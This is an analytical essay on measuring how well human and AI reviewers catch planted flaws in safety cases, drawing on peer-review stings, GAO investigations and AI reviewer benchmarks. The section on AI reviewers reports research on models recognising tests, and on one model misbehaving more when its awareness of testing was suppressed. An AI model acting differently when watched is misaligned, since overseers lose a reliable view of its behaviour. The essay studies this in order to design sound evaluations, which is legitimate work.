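Scoring takes a lot of work, and AI models can do part of it. Zubeldia and colleagues gave each review and the list of planted errors to three models from different companies, which voted on whether the review had found each error. If the vote was split or their confidence was low, one of the models judged again with the full paper. All three agreed on 93.5% of 4,084 decisions, and the second judgment reversed only 2.7%. The votes of any two models correlated at 0.90 to 0.93.

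The models agreed much less about objections to clean copies, where there was no answer key. The correlations were only 0.32 to 0.58 for general objections (those not about citations, numbers or mathematics).

One of the researchers also scored the reviews of a single astrophysics paper without seeing the panel's verdicts, and agreed with the panel on 127 of 132 decisions. In all five disagreements, the panel counted a detection that the researcher rejected, so the detection rate was slightly higher under the panel's scoring (34.8%) than under the researcher's (31.1%). The judges showed no sign of favouring reviews by models from their own company, although the researchers could not rule out a preference shared by all three judges, such as for a certain prose style.

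These figures are encouraging for matching comments to a key, but many of the planted errors were specific, such as a changed number. It is harder to decide whether a vague remark about test conditions describes the flaw in E4. A tester who uses a panel of models should have people rescore all the split votes and a random sample of the panel's decisions, and should leave false alarms to human experts.

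### How the rate of flaws affects vigilance

Reviewers may miss flaws partly because they seldom see any. In 2005, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had people search simulated baggage scans for target objects. When the share of scans with a target fell from 50% to 1%, the share of targets people missed quadrupled, according to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*. The paper also reports that trained radiologists and airport security officers are susceptible to this effect. In a screening game described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players spotted 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

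*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications and found that rarity makes people much more reluctant to report a target but has no clear effect on their ability to tell targets from other objects. Smaller studies reported larger effects, which suggests publication bias, so the true effect may be weaker. In a safety case review, the equivalent would be someone who sees an odd entry in a log and decides it is probably nothing.

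Airports counter this with threat image projection, in which software adds a stored X-ray image of a gun or bomb to the scan of a passenger's bag. When a screener spots the threat, the software tells them it was fictional. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) explain in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* that at many airports, screeners who detect too few of these images must retrain and pass a test before they resume work.

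At a European airport, screeners detected 88% of the fictional threats. But 51 screeners who rated a sample of the images judged that 34% contained visible errors or unrealistic scenarios, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. They found these problems in 65% of the images showing loose items in a tray, compared with 8% of those showing bags. Screeners may therefore have detected some of the threats by noticing that the images were fake.

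*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) tested whether planted targets help people find real ones. Students searched for a letter T among Ls, and 10% of the ordinary displays contained a T. Adding 50 displays that each contained a T raised the overall share to 25%, and the students found more of the Ts in the ordinary displays without raising more false alarms.

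Planting targets mostly improved detection of similar targets. In another of their experiments, students searched for the letters T and O, and one of them made up 80% of the planted targets. In ordinary displays, detection of that letter rose from 70.5% to 78.9%, while detection of the other rose from 66.9% to 69.9%, which could be due to chance.

Other results are less favourable. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting known targets did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes an earlier series of experiments that tried seven remedies. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback improved detection, and they also increased false alarms.

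It is unclear how much of this applies to safety cases. Becker's students typically took about three seconds to decide that a target was absent, and some misses in such experiments come from pressing the button too quickly. A reviewer who reads for a week is unlikely to have that problem. Flaws are also not rare in safety cases, judging by the 45 fallacies that Greenwell's two readers agreed on in three of them. But flaws serious enough to justify rejection may be rare, and a reviewer who has approved 30 cases in a row may treat approval as normal.

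If the effect does carry over, an occasional test with a critical flaw in half the copies will overstate reviewers' usual vigilance, at least once they notice how common the flaws are. The tester can reduce this problem by giving each reviewer only one or two cases.

Routine seeding, as at airports, would raise vigilance as well as measure it, so the detection rate would apply only while the seeding continued. The planted flaws would have to vary, or reviewers might become alert to a few kinds and no better at finding the rest. A regulator who receives ten safety cases a year can't hide hundreds of fakes among them. Routine seeding would be more practical for AI reviewers, or inside a company that reviews many small changes to its safety cases.

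### Testing AI reviewers

The wording of the prompt matters a great deal for AI reviewers. Zubeldia and colleagues gave Claude Code, a coding agent running Claude Opus 4.7, either a one-sentence request for a referee report or nearly 6,000 words of instructions. The longer prompt raised its detection rate by 32 percentage points on astrophysics papers and 39 on machine learning papers. The agent had the same tools with both prompts, but on the astrophysics papers it wrote and ran programs to check the numbers only when given the long instructions. With the short request, it just read the paper and replied.

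A 471-word prompt produced most of this gain. But on the astrophysics papers, it raised the false alarm rate of the three models working without tools from 1–9% to 17–27%. A detection rate therefore applies to a particular combination of model, prompt and tools. The tester should use the combination that will do the real reviews, and settle on it before seeing any results.

An AI reviewer can also give different answers to the same prompt, so the tester should run each copy several times in separate sessions. If a model has a 40% chance of finding a flaw in each independent run, it has a 92% chance of finding it at least once in five runs (1 − 0.6^5 ≈ 0.92). The 40% figure applies if the real review consists of a single run. If the real review will combine five runs, the tester should test the combination, including its false alarms, which also accumulate.

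Models can often tell when they are being tested. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models records of tests and of real use and asked which were which. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, and the newest model from each of three leading companies did better than its predecessors. The wording of the question also mattered. GPT-5.4 classified at most 5% of the exchanges in two of the benchmarks as tests when asked about the motivation behind them, but more than 89% when asked where they came from.

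A model may recognise a test without mentioning it. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, found that the internal activity of six open models differed between test questions and ordinary conversation, yet at least 93.9% of each model's answers to test questions showed no sign of awareness. They also mention an outside evaluator that declined to issue an alignment assessment of one leading model because the model so often said it was being evaluated.

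Evidence is mixed on whether awareness of being tested changes how models behave. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) cites an Anthropic experiment in which altering Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal activity to suppress mentions of being tested made it more likely to misbehave in some scenarios. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites research in which models behaved much the same whether or not their output mentioned being tested, and other research suggesting that recognising a test and acting on that recognition are separate abilities.

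An AI reviewer that suspects a test might search harder for errors than it would in real work. To check, the tester can tell the model in half the runs that the copy may contain a planted flaw. If the warning barely changes the model's detection rate, suspicion probably makes little difference to its reviewing. Li and colleagues recommend reporting a measure of test awareness alongside the results. The tester can get one by showing a fresh session of the model finished reviews, some from real work and some from tests, and asking it in several different wordings which are tests. Asking before the review would lead the model to suspect a test.

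### Consent and debriefing

Human reviewers should normally agree to a test in advance. The screeners in Riz à Porta and colleagues' study gave written consent, received their usual hourly pay, and knew they were rating artificial images. The American Psychological Association's ethics code, which that study followed, allows researchers to deceive participants only if the study's likely value justifies it and no design without deception would work. The code also requires researchers to explain the deception as early as they can and let participants withdraw their data.

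By this standard, a fully covert test is hard to justify when a board could agree to unannounced tests over the coming year. It is especially hard to justify when outside experts give up weeks of their time because they believe a real decision depends on them.

Employees may find it hard to refuse a test their manager supports. Someone outside the management line should ask for their consent, and managers should see only the combined results. This also makes the results more accurate, because a reviewer who fears for her job may report every slight doubt and reject cases she would normally accept. If the organisation wants to use the scores to decide who needs retraining, as airports do, it should tell reviewers beforehand.

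Debriefing should usually wait until everyone has finished, since one reviewer could reveal the flaw to the others. The tester then tells each reviewer which version she read, what the planted flaw was and which of her other comments the adjudicators confirmed. Reviewers should be able to challenge their scores before the results are final. If a reviewer argues that the planted flaw did no harm, the experts should reconsider it, because the answer key may be wrong.

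## What planted-flaw tests of human reviewers found

There doesn't seem to be a published trial that compared how often human reviewers accepted whole safety cases with planted flaws and clean copies of the same cases. Most of the evidence about human reviewers comes from scientific journals, research ethics boards and product certifiers. Some researchers measured how many planted flaws reviewers found, and others measured whether reviewers approved a flawed submission. The best-known tests did not include clean copies of the same submissions, so they don't show how much the flaws changed acceptance rates.

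### Assurance arguments

For safety arguments, the closest thing to a detection rate is the small overlap between the fallacies that Greenwell's two readers marked. These fallacies were already in the arguments rather than planted, and there was no answer key.

Graydon looked for better evidence while examining proposals to write assurance arguments in formal logic, which would let software check them. None of the 20 papers he surveyed had substantial evidence that this helps. Only one tried to show that there was a problem to solve, and it relied on Greenwell's count of fallacies. But none of the fallacies Greenwell counted is strictly formal. A strictly formal fallacy is one a reader could still see if meaningless symbols replaced the words. Graydon gives the example of a fictional Desert Bank. A program given the premises that Desert Bank is a bank and that banks are next to rivers will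 prove that Desert Bank is next to a river, though a person would see at once that "bank" has two meanings.

Graydon writes that how often human reviewers miss formal fallacies "remains unknown", and he proposes an experiment to find out. One group of volunteers would check an argument for informal fallacies only, and another would check it for both kinds. The experimenters would compare how long the groups took and count the formal fallacies they missed. He also suggests asking many people whether the same evidence is sufficient. Nobody would know the right answer, but if the judgements differed widely, at least some would have to be wrong. He thinks data from even one or two systems would be better than none. Neither experiment asks reviewers to accept or reject anything, so a test of approval would have to add that step.

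*An Empirical Evaluation of Structured Argumentation Using the Toulmin Argument Formalism* (Cheikes, Lehner and colleagues, 2004) tested how people judge arguments with deliberate gaps, to find out whether it helps to set out an argument in the form proposed by the philosopher Stephen Toulmin. That form, which also influenced GSN, has six parts: a claim, the grounds for it, a warrant connecting the two, backing for the warrant, possible rebuttals, and a qualifier such as "presumably".

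The 22 participants worked in the intelligence analysis group of a research company. Each read an article of under 2,000 words that argued either that better health care in the United States can also be cheaper or that the Saudi monarchy would fall within ten years. The researchers had edited both articles so that they looked reasonable but left obvious objections unanswered. Participants rated the argument's soundness on a five-point scale, worked through a short tutorial, set out the argument in Toulmin's form and rated it again.

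After this exercise, participants rated the health care argument 0.6 points less sound on average, but their ratings of the Saudi argument hardly changed. The drop is statistically significant only on a one-sided test. The experiment had no group that only reread the article, so rereading alone might have lowered the ratings. The exercise took 44 minutes on average, about twice as long as reading the article.

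The participants' versions of the same argument differed greatly. For the Saudi article, they listed anywhere from one to 22 grounds. Nine of the ten also listed at least one rebuttal, although the article contained none. These may have been their own objections, which would mean they had noticed the gap in the argument. But they may also have credited the author with considering objections that he never mentioned, in which case the template had helped to hide the gap.

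Participants then rated the other article's argument from somebody else's Toulmin diagram, before and after reading the article itself. They rated the health care argument 1.2 points sounder after reading the article. Cheikes and colleagues think it more likely that the diagrams were hard to follow than that they exposed weaknesses the prose concealed, because people who struggled most with a diagram also tended to rate it lowest relative to the article. Either way, people judged the same argument differently in the two formats, so a detection rate for reviewers who read GSN diagrams may not apply to those who read a written report.

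This experiment is the most similar to a safety case trial, but the similarity is limited. The articles were short, nothing depended on the ratings, and the researchers did not measure how many participants noticed that answers to objections were missing.

### Errors planted in medical papers

Medical journals have tested their reviewers on a much larger scale. Baxt and colleagues, in *Who Reviews the Reviewers?* (1998), wrote a fictitious report of a trial in which the drug propranolol relieved migraine. They planted 10 major and 13 minor errors in it and sent it to the reviewers of *Annals of Emergency Medicine*, who returned 203 reviews, 199 of them with a recommendation.

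| Recommendation | Reviewers | Major errors found | Minor errors found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept | 15 | 17% | 12% |
| Revise | 67 | 30% | 22% |
| Reject | 117 | 39% | 25% |

On average, these reviewers found about a third of the major errors, yet only 8% of them recommended accepting the paper as it stood. The paper contained ten major errors, and finding one could be reason enough to reject it. If each major error had an independent 34% chance of being found, 98% of reviewers would find at least one (1 − 0.66^10 ≈ 0.98). If there were only one planted error of the same difficulty, two-thirds would miss it. The low acceptance rate is therefore weak evidence of how reviewers would treat a safety case with one critical flaw.

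About 68% of the reviewers did not realise that the paper's results failed to support its conclusions. This is the error most like an unsound step to the top claim of a safety case. Since 59% recommended rejection and only 32% noticed this error, at least a quarter of the reviewers must have correctly rejected the paper for reasons other than its most important flaw.

Finding errors probably leads reviewers to reject, which would explain part of the pattern in the table. But reviewers who have already decided to reject a paper may list more faults to justify the decision, and careful reviewers may both notice more errors and be harder to please. Only a comparison with clean copies could separate these explanations.

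The *BMJ* ran a larger trial to test whether training helps. Schroter, Black and colleagues (2004), in *Effects of training on quality of peer review*, took three published reports of randomised trials, removed the authors' names, changed the titles, and planted nine major and five minor errors in each. About 600 reviewers agreed to take part, knowing the papers were part of a study. After reviewing the first paper, one group attended a full-day workshop, another received a self-teaching package, and a control group got no training. All three groups reviewed the second paper two to three months later and the third about six months after that.

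*What errors do peer reviewers detect* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008) reports that reviewers found an average of 2.58 of the nine major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third. These rates of 29–33% are close to the rate for the migraine paper. Reviewers most often noticed that the trial had assigned patients to treatments in a biased way. More than 60% of those who rejected each paper reported this error, compared with fewer than 40% of those who didn't. Reviewers were particularly likely to miss errors about the context of the study. *Improving transparency and scientific rigor in academic publishing* notes that in several studies of this kind, no reviewer found every error and some found none.

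Training helped a little. On the second paper, the self-taught group found an average of 3.14 major errors and the workshop group 2.96, compared with 2.13 for the control group. On the third, the figures were 3.37, 3.18 and 2.71. After the researchers adjusted for how well each group did at the start, these last differences could have been due to chance.

Training had a more lasting effect on reviewers' decisions than on their detection of flaws. The self-taught group rejected the second paper 92% of the time, compared with 76% for the control group. For the third paper, the rates were 91% and 74%. Schroter and colleagues considered rejection the right answer for papers this bad. But without clean copies, nobody can tell whether training made reviewers better at recognising bad papers or just readier to reject. Greater readiness to reject is plausible, because the gap in rejections persisted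 after the gap in detection had become uncertain. Anyone training a safety review board should therefore check whether it also starts rejecting more clean copies.

The trial probably overstates how well the *BMJ*'s reviewers perform in general, because fewer than half of those invited took part and the weaker ones tended to drop out. Reviewers who stopped after the first paper had found 2.11 of its major errors on average, compared with 2.67 for those who continued, and 58% had recommended rejection, compared with 70%. Some reviewers found the original articles while searching the literature. A few assumed that a published paper must be good, while others realised that someone had altered it and looked harder for errors.

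Later research on training is no more encouraging. Cochrane, which publishes reviews of medical evidence, examined ten studies and concluded that training may slightly improve reviewers' ability to detect errors. It also found that e-mails reminding reviewers to use a reporting checklist probably had little or no effect on how completely authors reported their studies.

More specific help may work better. *Accuracy in detecting inadequate research reporting by early career peer reviewers* describes a test with 119 real manuscripts and 119 researchers who had never reviewed a report of a randomised trial. Each completed an online training module and then used a tool to check whether a manuscript adequately reported eight key items and whether it had switched its main outcome. The beginners correctly classified an average of 6.39 of these nine points, against 5.03 for the journals' usual peer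 review. Random guessing would average 4.5. The comparison may overstate the tool's benefit, because ordinary reviewers don't set out to classify these nine points. The flaws were also native and simple, since the authors had just left out or changed something. A similar reviewing tool might help a safety reviewer notice that the tool lists (E4) are missing from Model M's case, but it would be less useful for judging whether failure at 40 easier tasks rules out a real attack.

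Journal reviewers and safety case reviewers are both specialists who judge whether written evidence supports a conclusion. But a journal reviewer is usually a volunteer who spends a few hours on a paper and never sees the raw data. A safety reviewer with months and access to the test logs could do much better. Rejecting a paper also does a journal little harm, since it has others to publish, while rejecting a safety case may delay an expensive project and annoy people the reviewer has to keep working with. I expect the low detection rates are more likely than the high rejection rates to carry over to hurried safety reviews.

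### The effect of a welcome conclusion

A safety case nearly always argues for the conclusion its readers hope is true. An experiment at two orthopaedic journals in 2008 and 2009 suggests that this can affect how reviewers judge it. Researchers wrote two versions of a report of an invented clinical trial, identical except that one reported a positive result and the other found no difference between the treatments. Both contained the same planted errors. The journals randomly assigned one version to each of 238 reviewers, and 210 returned a review.

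Of the reviewers who read the positive version, 97.3% recommended publishing it, compared with 80.0% of those who read the disappointing version. The first group found an average of 0.41 planted errors, and the second found 0.85. The first group also gave the methods section a higher score (8.24 against 7.53), although it was identical in both versions.

The researchers describe the invented trial as well designed, so the reviewers who recommended it were not necessarily wrong. The difference between the two groups is more informative, because the methods cannot explain it. Reviewers seem to have looked less hard for problems when they liked the result.

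Evidence about real submissions is less clear. *Publication bias in editorial decision making* reports that the odds of publication were 1.30 times as high for papers with positive results, after adjusting for the papers' quality and other characteristics. The uncertainty range was 0.87 to 1.96, which is consistent with anything from no bias to almost a doubling of the odds. The study looked only at which papers the journals published, so reviewers might still have scrutinised the positive ones less. The magazine Discover describes a later experiment with reviewers for a 2015 conference and notes that earlier experiments of this type, including one at a medical journal in 2010, generally found larger effects. The conference's reviewers may have been unusually aware of the problem.

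A tester could adapt this design to safety cases by writing two versions of the case for Model M, one recommending release and the other recommending delay, perhaps because the developer wants a larger safety margin. She would plant the same altered tool list in both. If reviewers found the flaw more often in the version recommending delay, the recommendation to release, which safety cases usually make, would be making them less critical.

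Reviewers can also disagree about papers that contain no planted flaws. Another group of researchers took one article from each of 12 leading psychology journals and resubmitted it to the same journal 18 to 32 months after publication, using invented authors and institutions (such as the Tri-Valley Center for Human Potential). Only three of the 38 editors and reviewers recognised an article. Nine articles went through review, and the journals rejected eight. Sixteen of the 18 referees recommended rejection, many because of "serious methodological flaws".

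These results don't establish that the reviewers were prejudiced against unknown institutions, because the researchers did not resubmit any articles under the original names for comparison. The journals also normally rejected 80% of submissions. If they had rejected papers at that rate regardless of merit, they would have turned down at least eight of the nine about 44% of the time. The reviewers may have been biased, or one panel's approval may have been a poor predictor of the next panel's decision. Some articles might also have seemed less original when they were resubmitted, although that doesn't explain the complaints about methods.

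A safety regulator, unlike a journal, doesn't have limited space to fill, so it has less reason to reject a sound submission. But if 89% of reviewers reject the clean copy, as happened in the psychology test, a planted flaw can lower acceptance by at most 11 percentage points, even if every reviewer notices it. Testers should therefore try the clean copy on a few reviewers before recruiting the rest.

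### Covert tests of approval bodies

Investigators have also sent fictitious submissions to organisations whose approval has real consequences. These tests resemble safety decisions more closely because the organisations thought someone would act on their answers.

In the United States, an institutional review board must approve a human trial of an experimental medical device before it begins. *Human Subjects Research* (Kutz, 2009), testimony to Congress, describes how the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal programmes, tested three of these boards. GAO investigators invented a company, a researcher and a device to help women heal after surgery, then wrote a deliberately vague study plan using information from the internet. The device matched several of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA)'s examples of significant-risk products. According to The Scientist's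 *Trial safety lacking, says GAO*, the investigators modelled it on a real product that the FDA had withdrawn from the market.

One board approved the study unanimously after asking the company to simplify its consent form. The board's minutes describe the device as "probably very safe". The investigators had falsely told the board that the Food and Drug Administration had cleared the device, and the board accepted this as a reason not to assess the risk further. A search of the agency's public database would have shown no clearance. The plan also mentioned tests on animals, but the board never asked to see the results.

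The other two boards asked so many questions that the investigators gave up. One wanted the animal results. The other wanted the diagram on which the surgeon would record his incisions, and one of its members called the proposal the "riskiest thing I've ever seen on this board". None of the three boards questioned the researcher's forged medical licence.

One of the three boards approved the proposal, but three boards are too few to estimate an approval rate. Even if GAO had chosen them at random, the true rate could have been anywhere from about 1% to 91%, and GAO had picked boards with relatively light paperwork. It also sent no sound proposal for comparison. But the three boards reacted so differently to the same proposal that a company's choice of board could clearly decide the outcome.

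GAO also found that one body's approval could make an applicant look more credible to another. The Department of Health and Human Services registered a review board that GAO had invented, and accepted the fake company's formal promise to follow the rules on human research. Three employees handled about 600 such applications a month and did not check whether the information was true. Officials expected that anyone who lied would be exposed later, when applying for federal money. Yet staff at one of the boards that rejected the study said the department's approval number had made the company look more credible.

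Safety cases rely on other people's approvals in the same way, such as a laboratory's accreditation or an earlier certificate. A tester could plant a certificate that nobody issued, as long as she gives reviewers a way to check it. Relias Media's *IRB seals fate by approving fake protocol in federal sting* reports that the board that approved the fake study announced its closure soon after the investigation. The possibility of such consequences is another reason to get a board's consent before testing it.

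The following year, GAO tested Energy Star, the American government's label for energy-efficient products. Its investigators set up four fictitious manufacturers and submitted 20 products that did not exist (*Energy Star Program*, 2010). Energy Star certified 15, rejected two and had not answered about the other three when the investigation ended. One of the certified products was a petrol-powered alarm clock the size of a small generator. Another was an air cleaner that the company's website showed as a space heater with a feather duster and fly strips attached.

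The programme relied mostly on self-certification, and the investigators claimed efficiency figures that met its requirements. Officials confirmed that probably nobody had read the alarm clock's description, because its figures were plausible and the online system called for a specific review only when figures looked unusual. When a dehumidifier's figures did look too good, Energy Star asked the company to confirm them and approved the product once the company e-mailed to say they were correct.

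Both of Energy Star's rejections resulted from requiring independent checks. Only four of the 20 products needed third-party verification. Energy Star rejected two of these after following up on the requirement, approved the air cleaner without checking what the company said, and did not respond about the fourth. It approved all 14 other products on which it reached a decision.

These numbers can't be used to predict results for safety cases, because Energy Star often did little more than compare a manufacturer's figures with a threshold. GAO also did not test the programme's later safeguards, such as checks on products already in shops. But someone reviewing an AI developer's safety case could take the same shortcut. If the developer's policy permits release when a model scores below a certain level on a set of tests, the reviewer may just confirm that the reported score is below that level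 and never ask whether the tests took place as described.

In Graham's *Energy Star Approval Gets Tougher*, an investigator explains that they started with fairly common products and moved on to odder ones after the first had passed with little scrutiny. A planted-flaw test could similarly, and easily, add one copy of the safety case with an absurd passage in a section that reviewers are supposed to read. Spotting the passage would take no skill, so a reviewer who missed it probably had not read the section, which would help explain why she missed subtler flaws there.

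In 2012 the *BMJ* and the *Daily Telegraph* investigated how medical devices were approved in the European Union, where manufacturers pay organisations called notified bodies to assess high-risk products before sale. Undercover reporters invented a metal hip implant based on one that its maker had recalled worldwide, and approached 14 notified bodies in five countries. The dossier disclosed the flaw, stating that tests had found potentially toxic levels of metal in the body. The implant still passed as having an acceptable design, according to Medical Xpress' *BMJ and Daily Telegraph's fake hip exposes failing European device regulation* (2012), which reproduces the *BMJ*'s announcement.

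It is less clear how far the hip got through the process. The reporters had applied for price quotations, and Newcastle University's *Telegraph reports on undercover investigation* describes the approvals in Slovakia and the Czech Republic as provisional. In Fierce Biotech's *EU notified bodies accused of improperly competing for device business*, a spokesman for SGS, another certifier, said that the company would have caught the problem in its technical review and denied the implant a certificate. He may have been right, but no full review took place to test his claim. The investigation is therefore stronger evidence about how eager some notified bodies were for business than about how many flaws their experts would miss.

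Notified bodies competed eagerly on cost, speed and promised rates of success, with prices ranging from €2,750 to €50,000. One in Hungary said that its clients rarely, if ever, failed. *Manufacturers offered helping hand with EU approval* (Cohen, 2012) describes a presentation in Seoul at which the Asian partner of a Czech notified body offered, in effect, to guarantee the implant access to the European market.

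This problem affects reviews by outsiders whom the developer selects and pays, as often happens in AI. A nuclear operator avoids it because it can't choose a more lenient national regulator. When an author needs only one approval, the most lenient reviewer matters more than the average one. If each of 14 reviewers had an independent 80% chance of rejecting a flawed case, an author who tried them all would still have a 96% chance that at least one would accept it (1 − 0.8^14 ≈ 0.96). A tester should therefore find out how the developer chooses its reviewers and include the ones it would be most likely to pick.

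## What planted-flaw tests of AI reviewers found

Nobody seems to have published a test that planted flaws in whole safety cases and measured how many an AI reviewer found, or how often it accepted the flawed copies. Researchers have tried AI models on assurance arguments in other ways, but the detection rates come from tests on scientific papers and range from about 1% to 81%. Those tests used models of very different ability, and their instructions, errors and scoring rules also varied widely.

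### Assurance arguments

In an early experiment, Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (*CoDefeater*, 2024) compared the defeaters, or reasons to doubt a claim, that GPT-3.5 found with those human analysts had found. They gave the model one claim at a time and asked for every defeater it could find. The claims came from two assurance cases, one for the system that protects the Large Hadron Collider from unstable beams and one for a drone's battery. Analysts had already listed 123 defeaters for these claims. GPT-3.5 fully matched more than half of them, partly matched more than a third and missed fewer than 15%.

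The AI reviewer tended to miss defeaters that questioned an unstated assumption. One claim in the collider's safety case depended on detecting the loss of a 10 MHz signal, and an analyst had asked whether that was the right signal to monitor. A similar doubt in the case for Model M would be whether the model was trying to succeed at the tasks, if the author had not stated this as an assumption.

GPT-3.5 also suggested five reasonable defeaters that the drone's analysts had overlooked, including an attack by birds. Other suggestions, such as budget constraints, were far-fetched. Gohar and colleagues did not report what share of its suggestions were useless, and a model that lists enough doubts will match most of the doubts on any list. The analysts' defeaters were also not necessarily flaws, because a good assurance case answers such doubts. GPT-3.5 was given only single claims, so it could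 not assess whether the case had answered them.

In *Examining Proposed Uses of LLMs to Produce or Assess Assurance Arguments*, the NASA researchers Graydon and Lehman (2025) criticised this whole line of research. They found 14 works on using language models with assurance cases, eight of which tried to measure whether doing so worked. Some had tested models' knowledge of notations such as GSN, although the answers are in online manuals. Others had checked whether a model could reproduce what people had written, as in the collider test. But the human-written versions came from papers older than the models' training cut-off, so the models might have been repeating them. The examples were also small academic ones. This last criticism applies less to the collider's case, which has 506 nodes, although GPT-3.5 never had to read it as a whole.

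In May 2025, Graydon and Lehman concluded that there was no evidence of an ability that would generalise to full safety arguments in any field. Models have improved a great deal since then, but their objection was to the tests, and improving the models does not resolve it.

The experiments in *LLMs as Judges* came closer to an ordinary review. Four models from 2024 and 2025 wrote 960 reviews of four assurance cases, using criteria based on the review stages that SCSC recommends. Two of the cases were for car systems, one was for a pump that delivers painkillers and one was for a messaging server. One assessor rated every review from 1 (best) to 5 for how informative, coherent and useful it was. Step-by-step instructions helped a lot. GPT-4.1's average informativeness rating on understanding the argument improved from 3.6 to 1.6, and to 1.25 with a worked example. All four models still sometimes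 made things up, for instance by referring to parts of the case that did not exist.

These ratings do not measure what share of the flaws the models found. The researchers said that no public answer key exists because companies keep such material private, but they could have made a small one from flaws already in the cases. Two of the cases gave the same label to different parts, and one left some claims unsupported because its authors ran out of space. Counting how often each model reported these flaws would have given a detection rate, though only for structural faults that ordinary software can also find.

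The models also scored the cases from 1 (totally correct) to 5 (full of errors). Their average scores were all between 2.5 and 3.75, but they agreed on individual scores only about as often as chance would predict (between -0.16 and 0.15 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), so a developer whose case got a good score from one model could not expect the same from another.

People disagree about defeaters too. In *Automating Quality Assessment of LLM-Generated Defeaters*, Rohlinger, Ratiu and Wagner (2025) used 172 defeaters that GPT-4 had written for the collider and for a car's cruise control. Two human reviewers had graded how well each one explained what was wrong, where, and why. For the "why", their agreement scores were -0.02 for the cruise control and 0.15 for the collider. Rohlinger and colleagues trained small classifiers to predict the grades and reported that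 these agreed with each reviewer better than the reviewers agreed with each other. But they tested the classifiers mainly on defeaters that the two reviewers had graded differently, so the reviewers' agreement was bound to be low. The best classifier also gave the top grade to 46 of 50 explanations for the collider.

None of this work measures whether a model can find a flaw in a safety case. The poor agreement between the human graders is a good reason to plant flaws, because the tester then at least knows what she changed.

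### Finding errors on request

Xi and colleagues tested five models from 2025 on 713 scientific papers, each altered to contain one error that undermined a main claim. They asked the models to list the passages most likely to contain a major error, starting with the most suspicious. The table shows how often the planted error was among the first three or first ten passages listed.

| Model | Within three passages | Within ten passages |
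|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 19.2% | 39.1% |
| DeepSeek Reasoner v3.1 | 16.3% | 35.2% |
| Grok 4 | 16.3% | 23.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 12.6% | 21.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 15.7% | 19.8% |

Even when told to look for an error and given ten guesses, the best model missed it in six papers out of ten. Detection rates were low partly because the researchers had discarded errors that seemed too easy. The gap between the models also depends on how many passages a person is willing to check. With three, GPT-5 was only 3.5 percentage points ahead of Gemini, but with ten it found almost twice as many errors.

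### Whether reviews change when the reasoning breaks

A model that can find an error on request may still not mention it in an ordinary review, or may mention it and recommend acceptance anyway. Dycke and Gurevych came closest to testing whether an AI reviewer's judgement depends on sound argument. They compared reviews of published papers with reviews of copies in which they had broken the reasoning, and measured changes in the number of comments about soundness, the share of positive remarks and the overall score, which is the nearest thing in their experiment to an acceptance decision.

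The researchers tested 12 AI reviewers, including general models with different prompts and systems built for reviewing. No reviewer responded significantly more to broken reasoning than to harmless edits on any of the three measures. To check that the measures could detect a response, the researchers created artificial reviews that mentioned the planted flaw and lowered the score. These differed clearly from the rest on all three measures. Their average effect was 1.7 times the normal variation between reviews, compared with at most 0.13 times for the real AI reviewers.

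The strongest models in this experiment, GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3, are now old. The reviews also varied so much that a small response could have gone unnoticed. After harmless edits to a paper, only 27% to 57% of the points in a new review overlapped with those in the old one, depending on the reviewer.

A later test suggests that the errors did have a small effect on the reviews. *ProReviewer* used 115 of the same altered papers, each with one error, and counted how often AI reviews mentioned the error as a weakness. Its own system, also called ProReviewer, did so in 27% of cases, the next best system in 21% and the worst in 2%. If a fifth of reviews mention the error, the average review gains only a fifth of a comment, and the variation that Dycke and Gurevych measured could easily hide a difference that small.

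Detection rates also depended on the kind of error. Some altered papers overstated a finding, for instance by presenting a correlation as a cause. ProReviewer caught 24% of these, while three rival systems built on a much larger model caught 9% or 10%. The rivals caught more (16% to 27%) when the planted error was in a result or a conclusion. A safety case makes a similar overstatement when it goes from "the model failed our tests" to "the model cannot do this", so the low rates are a bad sign for AI review of safety cases.

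*ProReviewer* also shows why ratings of review quality are a poor substitute for detection rates. Five experienced reviewers compared AI reviews without knowing which system had written them. They preferred ProReviewer's reviews to every rival's on three of the four aspects of quality, though those reviews found only 27% of the planted errors. AI judges gave ProReviewer and a rival, TreeReview, similar average quality scores (0.57 and 0.55 out of 1), but TreeReview found just 19% of the errors. The high ratings in *LLMs as Judges* could similarly hide a low detection rate.

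### What stronger reviewers catch and miss

Zubeldia and colleagues tested newer models and more kinds of reviewer, running 12 systems on their 357 planted errors in astrophysics and machine learning papers. The table shows eight of these systems. Three single models and Claude Code (Claude Opus 4.7 with tools) each appear twice, once with the one-sentence request and once with the detailed instructions of nearly 6,000 words.

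| Reviewer | Astrophysics, short request | Astrophysics, detailed instructions | Machine learning, short request | Machine learning, detailed instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11.9% | 37.3% | 11.1% | 51.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36.7% | 53.3% | 43.9% | 72.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 60.5% | 61.3% | 63.9% | 81.1% |
| Claude Code | 28.8% | 61.0% | 34.4% | 73.3% |

With the short request, GPT-5.5 found about five times as many errors as Gemini 3.1 Pro. Detailed instructions narrowed the gap by helping the weaker models most. In astrophysics, they more than tripled Gemini's detection rate but barely changed GPT-5.5's. Tools helped only when the model also had the right instructions. With the short request, Claude Code did worse than the same model without tools.

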